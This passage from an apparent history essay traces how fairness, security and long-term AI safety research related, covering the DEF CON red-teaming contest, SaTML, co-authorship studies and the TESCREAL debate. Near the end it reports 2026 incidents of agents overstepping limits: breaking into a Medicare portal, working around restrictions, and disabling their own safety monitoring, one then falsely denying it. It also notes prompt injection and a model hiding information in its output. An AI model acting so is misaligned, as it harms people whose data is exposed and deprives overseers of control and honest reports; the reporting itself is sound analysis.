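Security researchers had older ties to fairness research. Cynthia Dwork, who helped invent differential privacy in 2006, published one of the first mathematical definitions of fair treatment by an algorithm in 2012, with Moritz Hardt and other colleagues. Aaron Roth, whose lending example helped explain unfairness to a wider public, wrote a standard textbook on differential privacy with her. In both fields, researchers start with a vague demand, such as "don't reveal my record" or "don't treat me worse than someone like me", and look for a condition they can prove a program meets.

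Auditing also connected fairness and security research. Raji and Buolamwini tested commercial face-analysis products for unequal error rates from outside the companies, which had little wish to see their products fail. Researchers who test whether a model leaks its training data often work in the same position.

The two traditions met in public in August 2023, when DEF CON held a contest in red-teaming, or attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. The AI Village had the idea a year earlier, after visitors to its stand played with image generators and began testing them for racial and gender bias. One display put 1,000 generated pictures of "surgeons" beside 1,000 of "nurses". The contest almost didn't happen. After ChatGPT came out, AI companies' lawyers and press officers thought the organisers wanted to embarrass the companies, and by the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided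 to cancel.

Austin Carson of SeedAI, an organisation that campaigns for wider access to AI, helped to revive the red-teaming contest. Rumman Chowdhury, who had run Twitter's team on machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability, led the design of the challenges. She had already worked with the AI Village, which hosted the first "bias bounty", a version of the rewards companies pay hackers for finding security flaws. The White House science office supported the contest because it matched the office's own principles for AI. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) presented it as part of protecting Americans "from harm and discrimination".

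Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* gives the attendance as 2,244. Players tested models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, without knowing which company's model they were using. The format came from hacking contests, as did the rule that the companies get six months' notice before the results were published. But players were looking for faults related to information integrity, privacy and harm to society, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). CyberScoop reported that the contest revealed "wide gaps" in the models' safety systems.

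A rehearsal at Howard University in July had shown that one kind of fault was easier to grade than the other. A grader can quickly tell whether a model gave away a credit card number, but the AI Village's organiser found that he lacked the cultural background to grade some of the other entries, and concluded that no one person should. Fairness researchers had been saying for years that who does the judging affects the result. The contest was somewhat narrower in 2024. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes that year's version as "less flashy and more procedural" and says it was meant to resemble a realistic evaluation of a model.

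### A conference for all three groups

In December 2022, two workshops at NeurIPS invited security researchers. One was on existential risk, and its announcement did not mention fairness. Zhang, Li and colleagues organised the other, *Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning*, which they hoped would bring together people from security, privacy, fairness, ethics, game theory and machine learning. They did not list long-term safety. They called the workshop a "first attempt", although SafeML had tried something similar three years before.

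Two months later, all three groups did meet, at the first Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), which the IEEE, an engineers' association, held in Raleigh, North Carolina, from 8 to 10 February 2023. The programme committee chairs, Patrick McDaniel and Nicolas Papernot, were both security researchers. The call for papers, Papernot (2022), in *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, mentioned building "a unified, coherent scientific community". It invited work on attacks, defences, verification and privacy, and on fairness, accountability and transparency, the three words in FAccT's name.

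The SaTML proceedings (IEEE, 2023) contain 40 papers in nine sessions. The largest session, with nine papers, was on attacks against finished models and defences against them. Privacy and verification had five papers each. Fairness, collaborative learning, interpretability and model governance had four each, attacks during training had three, and "responsible AI" had two. Fairness and responsible AI, the subjects fairness researchers would recognise, together had six of the 40 papers, compared with two of 35 at SafeML. SaTML offered a reviewed publication, which SafeML had not, and this probably helped.

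Some of the papers would have been hard to publish anywhere else. One described how an attacker can exploit a model's fairness to reconstruct people's sensitive attributes. Another found that a method for making a model forget data worked but disadvantaged minority classes. Long-term safety researchers also contributed a survey, co-written by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, of ways to look inside neural networks. Apruzzese presented the paper on real attackers on the first day.

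Timnit Gebru gave a keynote at SaTML 2023. *Reflections on SaTML 2023* (2023), by researchers at the AI company Arthur who had a paper on the programme, reports that she asked whether people should build these technologies at all and answered with "a resounding no". She was criticising the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do more or less any intellectual task. She argued that merely giving people the impression that someone has built one can harm them. Kolter gave his talk about the pig at the same conference, and Steinhardt spoke about what can go wrong when developers align models with their idea of human behaviour. Six weeks before the pause letter, a leading critic of long-term safety and a long-term safety researcher both spoke at an event that security researchers had organised.

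The keynote had nearly the same title as a later paper by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who trace the pursuit of general intelligence to a group of movements that includes effective altruism and longtermism. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises one of their objections, that a generally intelligent system has "undefined" applications. Security researchers have reason to take this seriously even if they reject the rest of the argument, because it is hard to write a threat model for a system when nobody can say what it is for. But Arthur's researchers described the question of whether to build a system at all as the "unasked question" at SaTML, so Gebru seems to have been an exception in raising it there.

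Raji gave a keynote on auditing at the second SaTML, in Toronto in April 2024. Most of the third day was about attacks and defences. Wyllie (2024) reports in *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024* that Papernot was pleased that a community which had met at other people's conferences now had "its own home". Fairness researchers had gained a conference in 2018 for much the same reason. SaTML remained open to fairness and long-term safety researchers, but it also gave security researchers a place where they did not depend on either group.

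### Attacks on language models and agents

By 2026 security researchers no longer had to look for a realistic attacker. An AI agent that reads web pages and email for its user may obey text that somebody has planted there instead of obeying the user. Researchers call this prompt injection. At the fourth SaTML, in Munich that March, a team from Microsoft described it as the top security risk for language models. The conference programme also includes a study of 20 Canadian heads of information security, who were most worried about leaks through everyday use of AI assistants, people steering assistants to off-limits material, and fraud with faked voices. Few had tools to monitor agents while they ran.

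Researchers took up the work that was in demand, and some changed employers. Matthew Jagielski was at Google when he contributed to the first SaTML and at Anthropic by the fourth. Eugene Bagdasarian, who had shown in 2019 that protecting privacy can make models less accurate for minorities, gave a keynote on secure AI agents at the AISec (2025) workshop, where another speaker came from OpenAI. Stanford (2026) devoted whole sessions of a June meeting to prompt injection and to securing agents, with a speaker from Anthropic. Governments also wanted these skills. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and Papernot became co-director of the research programme of Canada's AI Safety Institute.

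A few of these security researchers did join the safety side. Goodfellow and Dawn Song signed the statement on extinction. A Microsoft paper presented at Munich showed that a language model can hide information in its own output and recover it later. The researchers induced this behavior, but they also discussed whether future models might start doing it unprompted, which is a long-term safety question. For most of the group, though, demand for their skills explains these moves better than a change in belief does. Anthropic hires people who can break its models, but a bank has reason to do the same, so a job at Anthropic is poor evidence that someone fears extinction.

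Security researchers also kept their older interests. The Munich conference had 123 accepted submissions, three times the number of papers in 2023, and its call for papers, posted by IEEE, still included "security, privacy, and fairness". Rachel Cummings, a privacy researcher, was one of the two programme chairs. SaTML's *4th IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* lists Moritz Hardt, who had started the fairness workshops in Montreal with Barocas in 2014, as a keynote speaker.

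This also helps explain why most accounts of the quarrel leave out security researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that even papers that try to bridge ethics and safety tend to omit robustness. Fairness and long-term safety researchers were competing to tell governments which harms to prioritize. Security researchers could work for either side, or for a company with no view, because all of them needed systems that did not fail under attack.

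## How large is the divide, and how well has it been measured?

Lists of organisers and signatories show that some people worked with both fairness and long-term safety researchers, but not how unusual those people were. Roytburg and Miller (2026) tried to find out by studying co-authorship. They report in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either "safety" or "ethics". About half would have done so by chance, and the way they labelled authors probably raised the figure.

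### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve venues: four for general machine learning, five for language processing, and FAccT, AIES and SaTML. They searched for papers that used at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. In a test on 225 papers, the keywords found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but also matched many irrelevant ones. A language model therefore read each title and abstract and discarded papers whose main subject was neither safety nor ethics. Two people checked 120 of its decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113. This left 6,442 papers.

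Roytburg and Miller used a language model to choose which papers to keep, then classified those papers by keyword. Papers with only safety keywords were "pure safety", those with only ethics keywords were "pure ethics", and the 609 with both were "mixed". They classified authors by roughly the same rule, pooling the results from all of each author's papers. Of the 4,564 authors with more than one paper, 27% were pure safety, 22% pure ethics and 51% mixed. Among authors with only one paper, about 9% were mixed. Some authors were probably labelled mixed because of a stray word, since the safety keywords included terms as general as "testing" and "validation".

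Homophily is the share of ties that join members of the same group, where a tie means that two people have written a paper together. It was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. The overall figure is higher than both of the others, which looks like a mistake but isn't. Suppose there are 100 ties between safety authors. The rest follows:

- Safety authors have 73.5% of their ties within safety, so there must be about 36 ties between the groups (100 ÷ 136 = 73.5%).
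- Ethics authors have 68.2% of their ties within ethics, so there must be about 77 ties between ethics authors (77 ÷ 113 = 68%).
- Of all 213 ties, 177 stay within a group, which is 83.1%.

The 36 ties between the groups lower both groups' figures, but they count only once in the total.

If ties formed at random, about 51% would connect two authors from the same group. This baseline comes from cutting every tie in half and rejoining the halves at random. Safety authors hold 55.3% of the halves and ethics authors 44.7%, so the probability that two rejoined halves come from the same group is 0.553² + 0.447².

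| Ties | Observed | Random mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety with safety | 100 | 65 |
| Safety with ethics | 36 | 105 |
| Ethics with ethics | 77 | 43 |
| Share within a group | 83% | 51% |

By these figures, researchers wrote with the other side about a third as often as they would have if they had chosen co-authors regardless of subject.

The arithmetic works only if every author belongs to one of two groups, so the calculation most likely put each mixed author on the side that their keywords leaned towards. Roytburg and Miller's description of the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics" suggests instead that they left mixed authors out, but that would have produced a different figure. If a pure safety author and a pure ethics author wrote a paper together, its keywords would count towards both of them, and at least one would become mixed.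 Pure authors therefore have no ties to pure authors on the other side, and their homophily would be 100%.

This way of labelling people also inflates the result. Suppose a fairness researcher and a safety researcher, each with one paper of their own, write another together that is full of safety keywords. The fairness researcher may then count as a safety author, and their collaboration as one within safety. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% was well above the figures from copies of their network with randomly shuffled labels. But shuffling also removes any similarity in labels that comes from writing together, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to that similarity.

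Their second network avoids this problem. It links papers instead of people, joining any two that share an author, and labels each paper only by its own words. Homophily in this network was 71.2%. By the same arithmetic, random mixing would give 52%, and ties between safety and ethics papers were about 60% as common as expected by chance. This network probably gives the better estimate. People who published repeatedly tended to stay on one side, but crossing over was far from rare.

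Roytburg and Miller also measured how many steps of co-authorship separated researchers. Co-authors are one step apart, and two people who share a co-author are two steps apart. Of pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author, 16.9% were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled, so the groups were modestly further apart than chance would predict. The share was 23.6% for pairs within safety and only 15.0% for pairs within ethics, so an ethics author was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety author than of another ethics author. At seven steps, the difference between cross-group and within-group pairs was no longer statistically significant.

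### How much depends on a few people

Roytburg and Miller called the connection between the groups fragile because it depended on so few people. The best-connected 1% of authors accounted for 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. But when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the top 1% still accounted for 52.9%, so most of the concentration is unrelated to the divide between the two fields. In any research network, a few people write with many others, and the shortest path between two researchers who haven't worked together tends to run through them.

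A group of doctoral students in social science found a similar pattern within AI safety alone. They built a network from 200 papers published between 2015 and 2025 by 1,815 authors. Fewer than a tenth of the authors had more than one affiliation, often because they had moved between a university and a company. These people made up over 60% of the top quarter of authors, ranked by how often each lay on the shortest path between two others. The students chose the papers by hand to represent what practitioners regard as the canon. Readers objected that 200 was too few and that the choice reflected the tastes of particular online communities. The network can't be used to measure the divide because it contains no separate ethics group, but it suggests that reliance on a few well-connected people is normal.

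Roytburg and Miller provide better evidence that the links between the groups are fragile. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, about 9% of the total, homophily among the rest rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. These authors were more likely than others to work across the groups. This fits the history of the shared workshops, which relied on Weller, Krakovna and a few other organisers.

### What counts as a safety paper

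In November 2026, Silva and Oduro independently checked the network study in *Whose Safety?*. They had classified papers from many of the same conferences, using a different language model and their own definitions. Among the 4,317 papers that both studies had labelled, they agreed with 81.1% of the network study's "ethics" labels but only 27.3% of its "safety" labels. They put 31.0% of the "safety" papers under reliability and explanation, 32.1% under general machine learning and 9.6% under ethics.

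The disagreement is mostly about definitions. Silva and Oduro counted a paper as safety if it was about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems to address dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition that included robustness, verification and all kinds of explainability, much as "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" did. Both definitions are in use, but the 2023 dispute was not about reliability problems such as whether an image classifier can estimate its own uncertainty. If only about a quarter of the "safety" papers fit the narrower definition, the homophily figures mainly describe how often ethics researchers write papers with people who work on reliable machine learning. The figure for long-term safety researchers could be higher or lower.

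Even the narrower definition covers more than concern about catastrophe. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro confirmed, 72% were about interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming. Only 28 dealt mainly with biological risk, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or ways to control a system that might be working against its developers.

Their own results show where people publish, based on 69,290 papers at ten conferences. Between 2020 and 2025, 97.1% of safety papers appeared at general conferences on machine learning or language processing, and only 63 appeared at the three ethics conferences they covered. That pattern is consistent with two separate communities, but the general conferences also published 65.8% of ethics papers, and the share at ethics conferences fell from 40% in 2020–22 to 32% in 2023–25. On this evidence, founding FAccT did not take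 fairness research out of machine learning.

The measured size of the divide depends heavily on what counts as "ethics", however. Silva and Oduro included work on protecting privacy, which made up almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest general conferences. Security researchers do much of that work. At FAccT and AIES, by contrast, many papers were about governance, accountability or giving affected people a say. General conferences rarely published such papers, so safety researchers were least likely to come across the fairness researchers who wrote them.

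The subjects differed too. Some harm to people or social groups appeared in 77.8% of ethics abstracts, compared with 11.3% of safety abstracts. Only eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro had set out to document this gap. They acknowledged that their rules produced part of the result, because they generally classed research on social bias in language models as ethics. They therefore also recorded the vocabulary each abstract used. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety.

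Roytburg and Miller combined all six years of papers into one co-authorship network, and nearly half of those papers date from 2024 and 2025. They found 34 safety papers in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Most of the safety papers therefore appeared after the public quarrel, and many of their authors may never have attended a shared workshop. The network could show strong separation even if everyone who worked across the groups in 2019 still did, because newcomers would outnumber them.

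### Whether papers discuss the other field

Two people can argue with each other's work for years without writing a paper together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for this kind of contact in a revised version of their study, which covers 3,555 papers. A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement measured how directly the paper discussed the other field's positions, whether to criticise or to build on them. Integration measured how far it brought the two fields' concerns into one framework. The combination placed each paper in one of four modes:

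| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 3,392 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | low | high | 72 |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 |

Disengaged papers make up 95.4% of the total, a share that the scoring rules can explain without a near-complete breakdown in communication. A paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never discusses the other field as a field, even if it uses that field's methods. A study of whether a bank's model turns away good borrowers from a minority would count as disengaged unless it also discussed AI safety. "To be Robust or to be Fair" showed that a defence against attackers can make a classifier less fair, but it would probably count as disengaged too, because combining two technical subjects also earns a low score for integration.

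Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to engage with the tensions between the fields. But we can't tell from their scores whether researchers are refusing to engage or just specialising, and most research papers are about one narrow problem. To know whether 95.4% is high, we would need the same figure for two neighbouring fields whose researchers get on well, such as robotics and computer vision.

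The two fields' topics overlapped much more than one would expect from the 95.4% figure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed risks and remedies for each field, then matched papers to both lists. Among disengaged papers, 17% of the categories assigned to ethics papers came from the safety list, and 28% of those assigned to safety papers came from the ethics list. Researchers often worked on topics the other field also studied without mentioning that it did, perhaps because they did not know.

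The small categories are less certain than the large one. A human checked the model's scores for 272 papers. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was at first 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, and rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after a review. That is acceptable for such a subtle judgement, but the small categories are very sensitive to mistakes. If the model had wrongly marked 1% of the disengaged papers, that would be 34 papers, more than the whole confrontation category.

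Confrontation was more common in ethics papers (26 papers, or 1.48%) than in safety papers (six, or 0.34%). This fourfold difference is not a reliable measure of how hostile each group was, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blogs and social media, and long-term safety researchers did much of their arguing on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. FAccT also welcomes papers that criticise a field's assumptions, whereas an AI company's list of publications is unlikely to include an attack on ethics research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also counted everything published at AIES as ethics, including the alignment papers.

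Safety papers accounted for 38 of the 59 cases of bridging. In the 163 papers outside the disengaged group, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recorded 1,254 positions on particular risks and remedies. Of these positions, 71% endorsed the risk or remedy, 26% accepted it with reservations, and 1.4% rejected it outright. Published research was much milder than the open letters of 2023, even where it addressed the other field directly.

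Adversarial examples were the largest subject at SafeML in 2019, but none of the 59 bridging papers dealt with adversarial robustness. The researchers who now write about both fields have largely moved to other shared subjects, mainly values and governance. Bridging papers cited discrimination as a harm more often than disengaged papers did but were less likely to offer a method for reducing it, though neither difference was statistically significant.

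Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found one sign of convergence. They used a program that represents the meaning of a title and abstract as a list of numbers, and found that the two fields' papers had grown more alike over the years. Safety papers had moved towards ethics papers more than the reverse. The researchers cautioned that some of the recent change may come from AI writing tools, which make prose more uniform.

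### A study that could date the split

None of this evidence can show when the groups separated. The co-authorship network begins in 2020, so it can't be compared with an earlier period. The matching of SafeML's reviewers with the fairness conference's committees goes back to 2018, but it covers only 44 people.

Both large studies also use only two groups, so they misclassify security researchers. Roytburg and Miller included 112 papers from SaTML. Their keyword lists put prompt injection and adversarial testing under safety but data privacy under ethics. A security researcher who wrote one paper on prompt injection and another on data privacy would appear to connect safety and ethics, even if they had never worked with a fairness researcher or a long-term safety researcher.

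A study that could date the split would run from 2014, the year of the first FAT/ML workshop, to 2023. It would collect programme committees, organisers and co-authors for each year from the meetings of all three groups, and it would need to do four things differently:

- Label people by their earlier work, leaving out anything they wrote with the collaborator in question, so that writing together cannot make two people look alike.
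- For each year and each pair of groups, divide the number of ties by the number that random mixing would produce. Otherwise, the growth of one group can look like separation.
- Follow people who were active before 2018 separately from newcomers.
- Repeat the calculation for two neighbouring fields that have not quarrelled, to see how much separation specialisation normally causes.

The possible explanations predict different results. If new places to publish drove fairness and long-term safety researchers apart, ties between them should start to fall around 2018. A fall that began in 2021 would point to the dispute at Google. If the open letters caused the split, committees should change in 2023 and papers a year or so later, so the study would have to be extended to capture the change in papers. Ties that were scarce throughout would suggest that the groups never came together. If only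 newcomers worked exclusively with one group, the cause would be growth and recruitment rather than quarrels between researchers.

Finding enough long-term safety researchers in the early years would be difficult. Silva and Oduro found only 34 safety papers at ten conferences in 2020, and earlier years probably had fewer. The study would have to include technical reports and co-written forum posts, and even then a few collaborations could change the result for a whole year. It could probably detect a difference between 2016–2018 and 2021–2023, but not changes from month to month.

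## Did differences in values drive them apart?

Suppose a foundation has $10 million and two good proposals. One team would audit banks' lending models, and expects to win loans for 20,000 people whom the models wrongly turned away. The other would study how to control advanced AI, and might lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. (These are made-up figures.)

A longtermist would multiply each benefit by its probability. About eight billion people are alive, so lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. If a trillion people could live in the future, and their lives count equally, it saves about a million, far more than the first proposal would help. A fairness researcher might reject this calculation. The banks have wronged 20,000 people, many of them from communities that lenders have long turned away, and the banks could stop. Ending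 that harm may seem more urgent than slightly improving the odds for people who do not exist yet. No experiment would settle this disagreement, because the two could agree on every fact about AI and still spend the money differently.

Values matter less if the danger is large. If the research lowered the chance of extinction by one in a thousand, it would save eight million people now alive, on average, and the foundation could choose it without counting anyone unborn. Somebody may therefore put extinction first because they have unusual values, or because they care about living people, as most people do, and think the danger is high.

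### Two articles from 2016

Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, made an early version of the distraction argument in a June 2016 New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She complained that warnings about superintelligence had "attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences" while companies were building racism and sexism into systems already in use. She wrote that the loudest voices in the debate were affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat was perhaps a machine more powerful than humans, but that for people who already faced bias, "the threats are here."

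Crawford's argument is partly about values but mostly about experience. She was suggesting that people notice the dangers they are exposed to, and that people whom existing systems treat well have to imagine dangers instead.

That October, Crawford and Calo developed the argument in *Nature*. They had helped organise the White House workshops that summer, and thought the discussions had exposed a blind spot. Hospitals and courts were using AI without an agreed way to measure its lasting effects on the people involved. They described three existing responses. Companies followed rules and fixed what the public complained about, designers asked future users about their values, and commentators discussed thought experiments, such as a machine that takes over the world or a driverless car that has to choose whom to kill. Crawford and Calo called all three valuable but insufficient, and wanted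 a fourth, "social-systems analysis", in which researchers would study a system's effects on everyone it touches and could conclude that nobody should build it.

One of Crawford and Calo's examples was a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most cases but advised doctors to send people with asthma home, even though asthma put them at high risk. The hospital had always sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in its records as needing further treatment. A long-term safety researcher would have recognised this fault, because the model fit its training data without doing what the doctors wanted. Crawford and Calo looked for the cause in hospital guidelines and insurance policies as well as in the model.

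Crawford and Calo also mentioned a proposed "red button" for stopping a Google system that seemed to be getting out of control, citing a paper co-written by Stuart Armstrong, a long-term safety researcher. They listed it with Google's repair of a program that had labelled a black couple as gorillas, as examples of steps companies take to avoid trouble. Armstrong's work was meant for much more capable machines, but Crawford and Calo saw it as another case of a company regulating itself.

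### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a much harsher charge in 2024. They traced the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They called the movements they held responsible "TESCREAL", after their initials:

- transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings;
- extropianism, an organised form of transhumanism from around 1990;
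- singularitarianism, which expects machines to improve themselves until they far surpass people;
- cosmism, which looks forward to settling space and re-engineering the universe;
- rationalism, a community that tries to reason better;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism.

Jaiswal sets out Gebru and Torres's reasons for treating these movements as one bundle. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, the other movements are closely connected to it, and many people belong to several of them. Gebru and Torres also quoted discriminatory statements by leading members, and pointed to a preoccupation with IQ that they thought came from the early eugenicists. Billionaires sympathetic to these ideas had paid for much of the race to build general intelligence, though Gebru and Torres accepted that not everyone in that race shared the ideas behind it.

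Crawford had accused people who worried about superintelligence of focusing on the wrong dangers. Gebru and Torres argued that these people were helping to cause harm, because a company could call itself an "AI safety" organisation while releasing unsafe products and avoiding responsibility for them. A fairness researcher who believed this would have little reason to share a workshop with long-term safety researchers.

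*Against TESCREALISM* argues that the history proves nothing, because by the same reasoning anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist. It is right that an idea can be true whoever first held it. But this does not answer the evidence about what leading members say today, although a few statements cannot show how common such views are. It also does not answer the critics' objection to building systems with undefined uses.

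In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan conceded that the label could help outsiders. Brennan points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying AI will lead to deaths, yet both assume that AI will soon make the future very strange. But Brennan objected that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the beliefs the label covers as if they accepted them all. In Brennan's experience it is "not uncommon" for an effective altruist to worry about advanced AI without wanting to enhance humanity or settle space. Brennan gives no figures, so this could be true of a tenth of effective altruists or most of them. Still, nobody needs longtermism to fear a disaster that they expect in their own lifetime, and people who worry about advanced AI generally expect it well before 2100.

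For this reason Brennan thought the real disagreement was factual. In his view, people who believe that AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it, people who don't will worry about something else, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it." That is true when people's estimates of the danger are high, but not when they are very low. If the chance of extinction is put at one in a billion, only someone who counts people not yet born, and is willing to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous numbers, would want to spend money on prevention. For estimates in between, it is hard to tell from outside whether someone's values or their estimate of the danger explains what they worry about.

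### Does one concern displace the other?

The distraction argument has three premises: attention and money are limited, concern about extinction by AI displaces concern about present harms, and extinction by AI is speculative. The conclusion is that society loses when attention and money shift from present harms to extinction.

Nobody disputes the first, but it proves less than it seems to, because the total can grow. For example, a newspaper might run ten articles a month about AI, five of them on discrimination. After ChatGPT, it might run 50, with 15 on discrimination. The subject's share would have fallen from 50% to 30%, while the number of articles on it would have tripled. A fairness researcher could reasonably complain about the smaller share, and a long-term safety researcher could just as reasonably point to the increase in articles on discrimination.

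In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) divided the second premise into four alleged effects of talking about extinction: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, companies steering debate towards the future, and politicians legislating for it. They asked whether each had happened, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the worry about extinction. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

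Swoboda and colleagues judged the argument "largely unsupported", though they allowed for some trade-offs. Removing bias from training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent human extinction. They give little evidence about causes either way, mostly offering a plausible alternative to each claim instead of measuring anything. One of the seven researchers, Risto Uuk, worked for the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter.

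Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested this directly in three online experiments in the first half of 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

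The headlines about existential risk worked as one would expect. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effects on immediate harms were less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | first | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
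| Likelihood (1 to 10) | second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The only sign of distraction is the fall in perceived impact in the second experiment, but its p-value was just above 0.05 and the fall did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group of the third experiment thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

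The article's title is slightly stronger than these numbers support. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. The measure is also a problem, because participants can rate both dangers nine out of ten, while the distraction argument is about limited resources. Asking people to divide $100 between the two dangers would have been a closer test. Five headlines in one sitting are also a weak substitute for a year of news.

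More important, fairness researchers were mostly worried about what ministers, editors and foundations thought, rather than what survey participants thought. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented harms.

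Erich Grunewald looked for such effects in 2023, and Swoboda and colleagues relied on his findings. He found that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew after the risk of extinction from AI became a major news story, and that foundations kept funding work on present harms. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a three-year grant of $1.33 million, following a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 covered bias, fraud and job losses.

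The British summit at Bletchley Park is the best evidence on the other side, since three of its four round tables on risks covered subjects related to catastrophe. Grunewald compared it to a climate summit, which focuses on warming because habitat loss and air pollution are easier to handle locally. But the summit's emphasis did not persuade all British legislators. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

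This is reasonable evidence that concern about present harms did not collapse in 2023, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the talk of extinction. The summit might have focused entirely on fairness researchers' concerns, or it might not have taken place. Grunewald also wrote within months of the open letters, and foundations often take longer than that to change their plans.

### The 2026 incidents and the charge of speculation

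Critics who called the danger "speculative" meant that it rested on thought experiments about machines nobody had built. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to *Nature*'s editorial, quotes a *Washington Post* article that called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk". By 2026, companies had actual incidents to report.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for Australian Medicare data. The government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI also described two agents that took routine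 instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, one of which then falsely denied it, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

How much these incidents matter to the argument about extinction depends on which step one looks at. Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual argument in five steps:

| Step | Evidence from the incidents |
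|---|---|
| People fail to specify exactly what they want from a system | Strong: agents went beyond what their operators intended |
| The system adopts useful intermediate goals, such as gaining resources or staying switched on | Weak: an agent may get round an obstacle just to finish its task |
| It improves itself until it far surpasses people | None |
| It resists correction | Some: agents weakened their monitoring, though OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence |
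| People cannot regain control | None: Anthropic, for one, could still cut off its internal tests from the live internet |

The incidents make it unreasonable to call the first step speculative, because they show that AI systems can act against their operators' wishes on other people's computers with no attacker involved, much as Amodei and his co-authors had feared in 2016. But nobody can calculate a probability of extinction from these incidents. Anthropic called the impact of its cases minimal, and Australia's prime minister said the same of the direct effects of the Medicare breach, while calling the incident "completely unacceptable". The government only heard of the breach months later, which is worrying for a different reason, since people can only correct a system once they know what it has done.

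A break-in at a health-data portal is also a present harm. People's records were at risk, a company was responsible, and the public found out late. A fairness researcher who had never thought about superintelligence would want to investigate it.

### Attempts to dissolve the opposition

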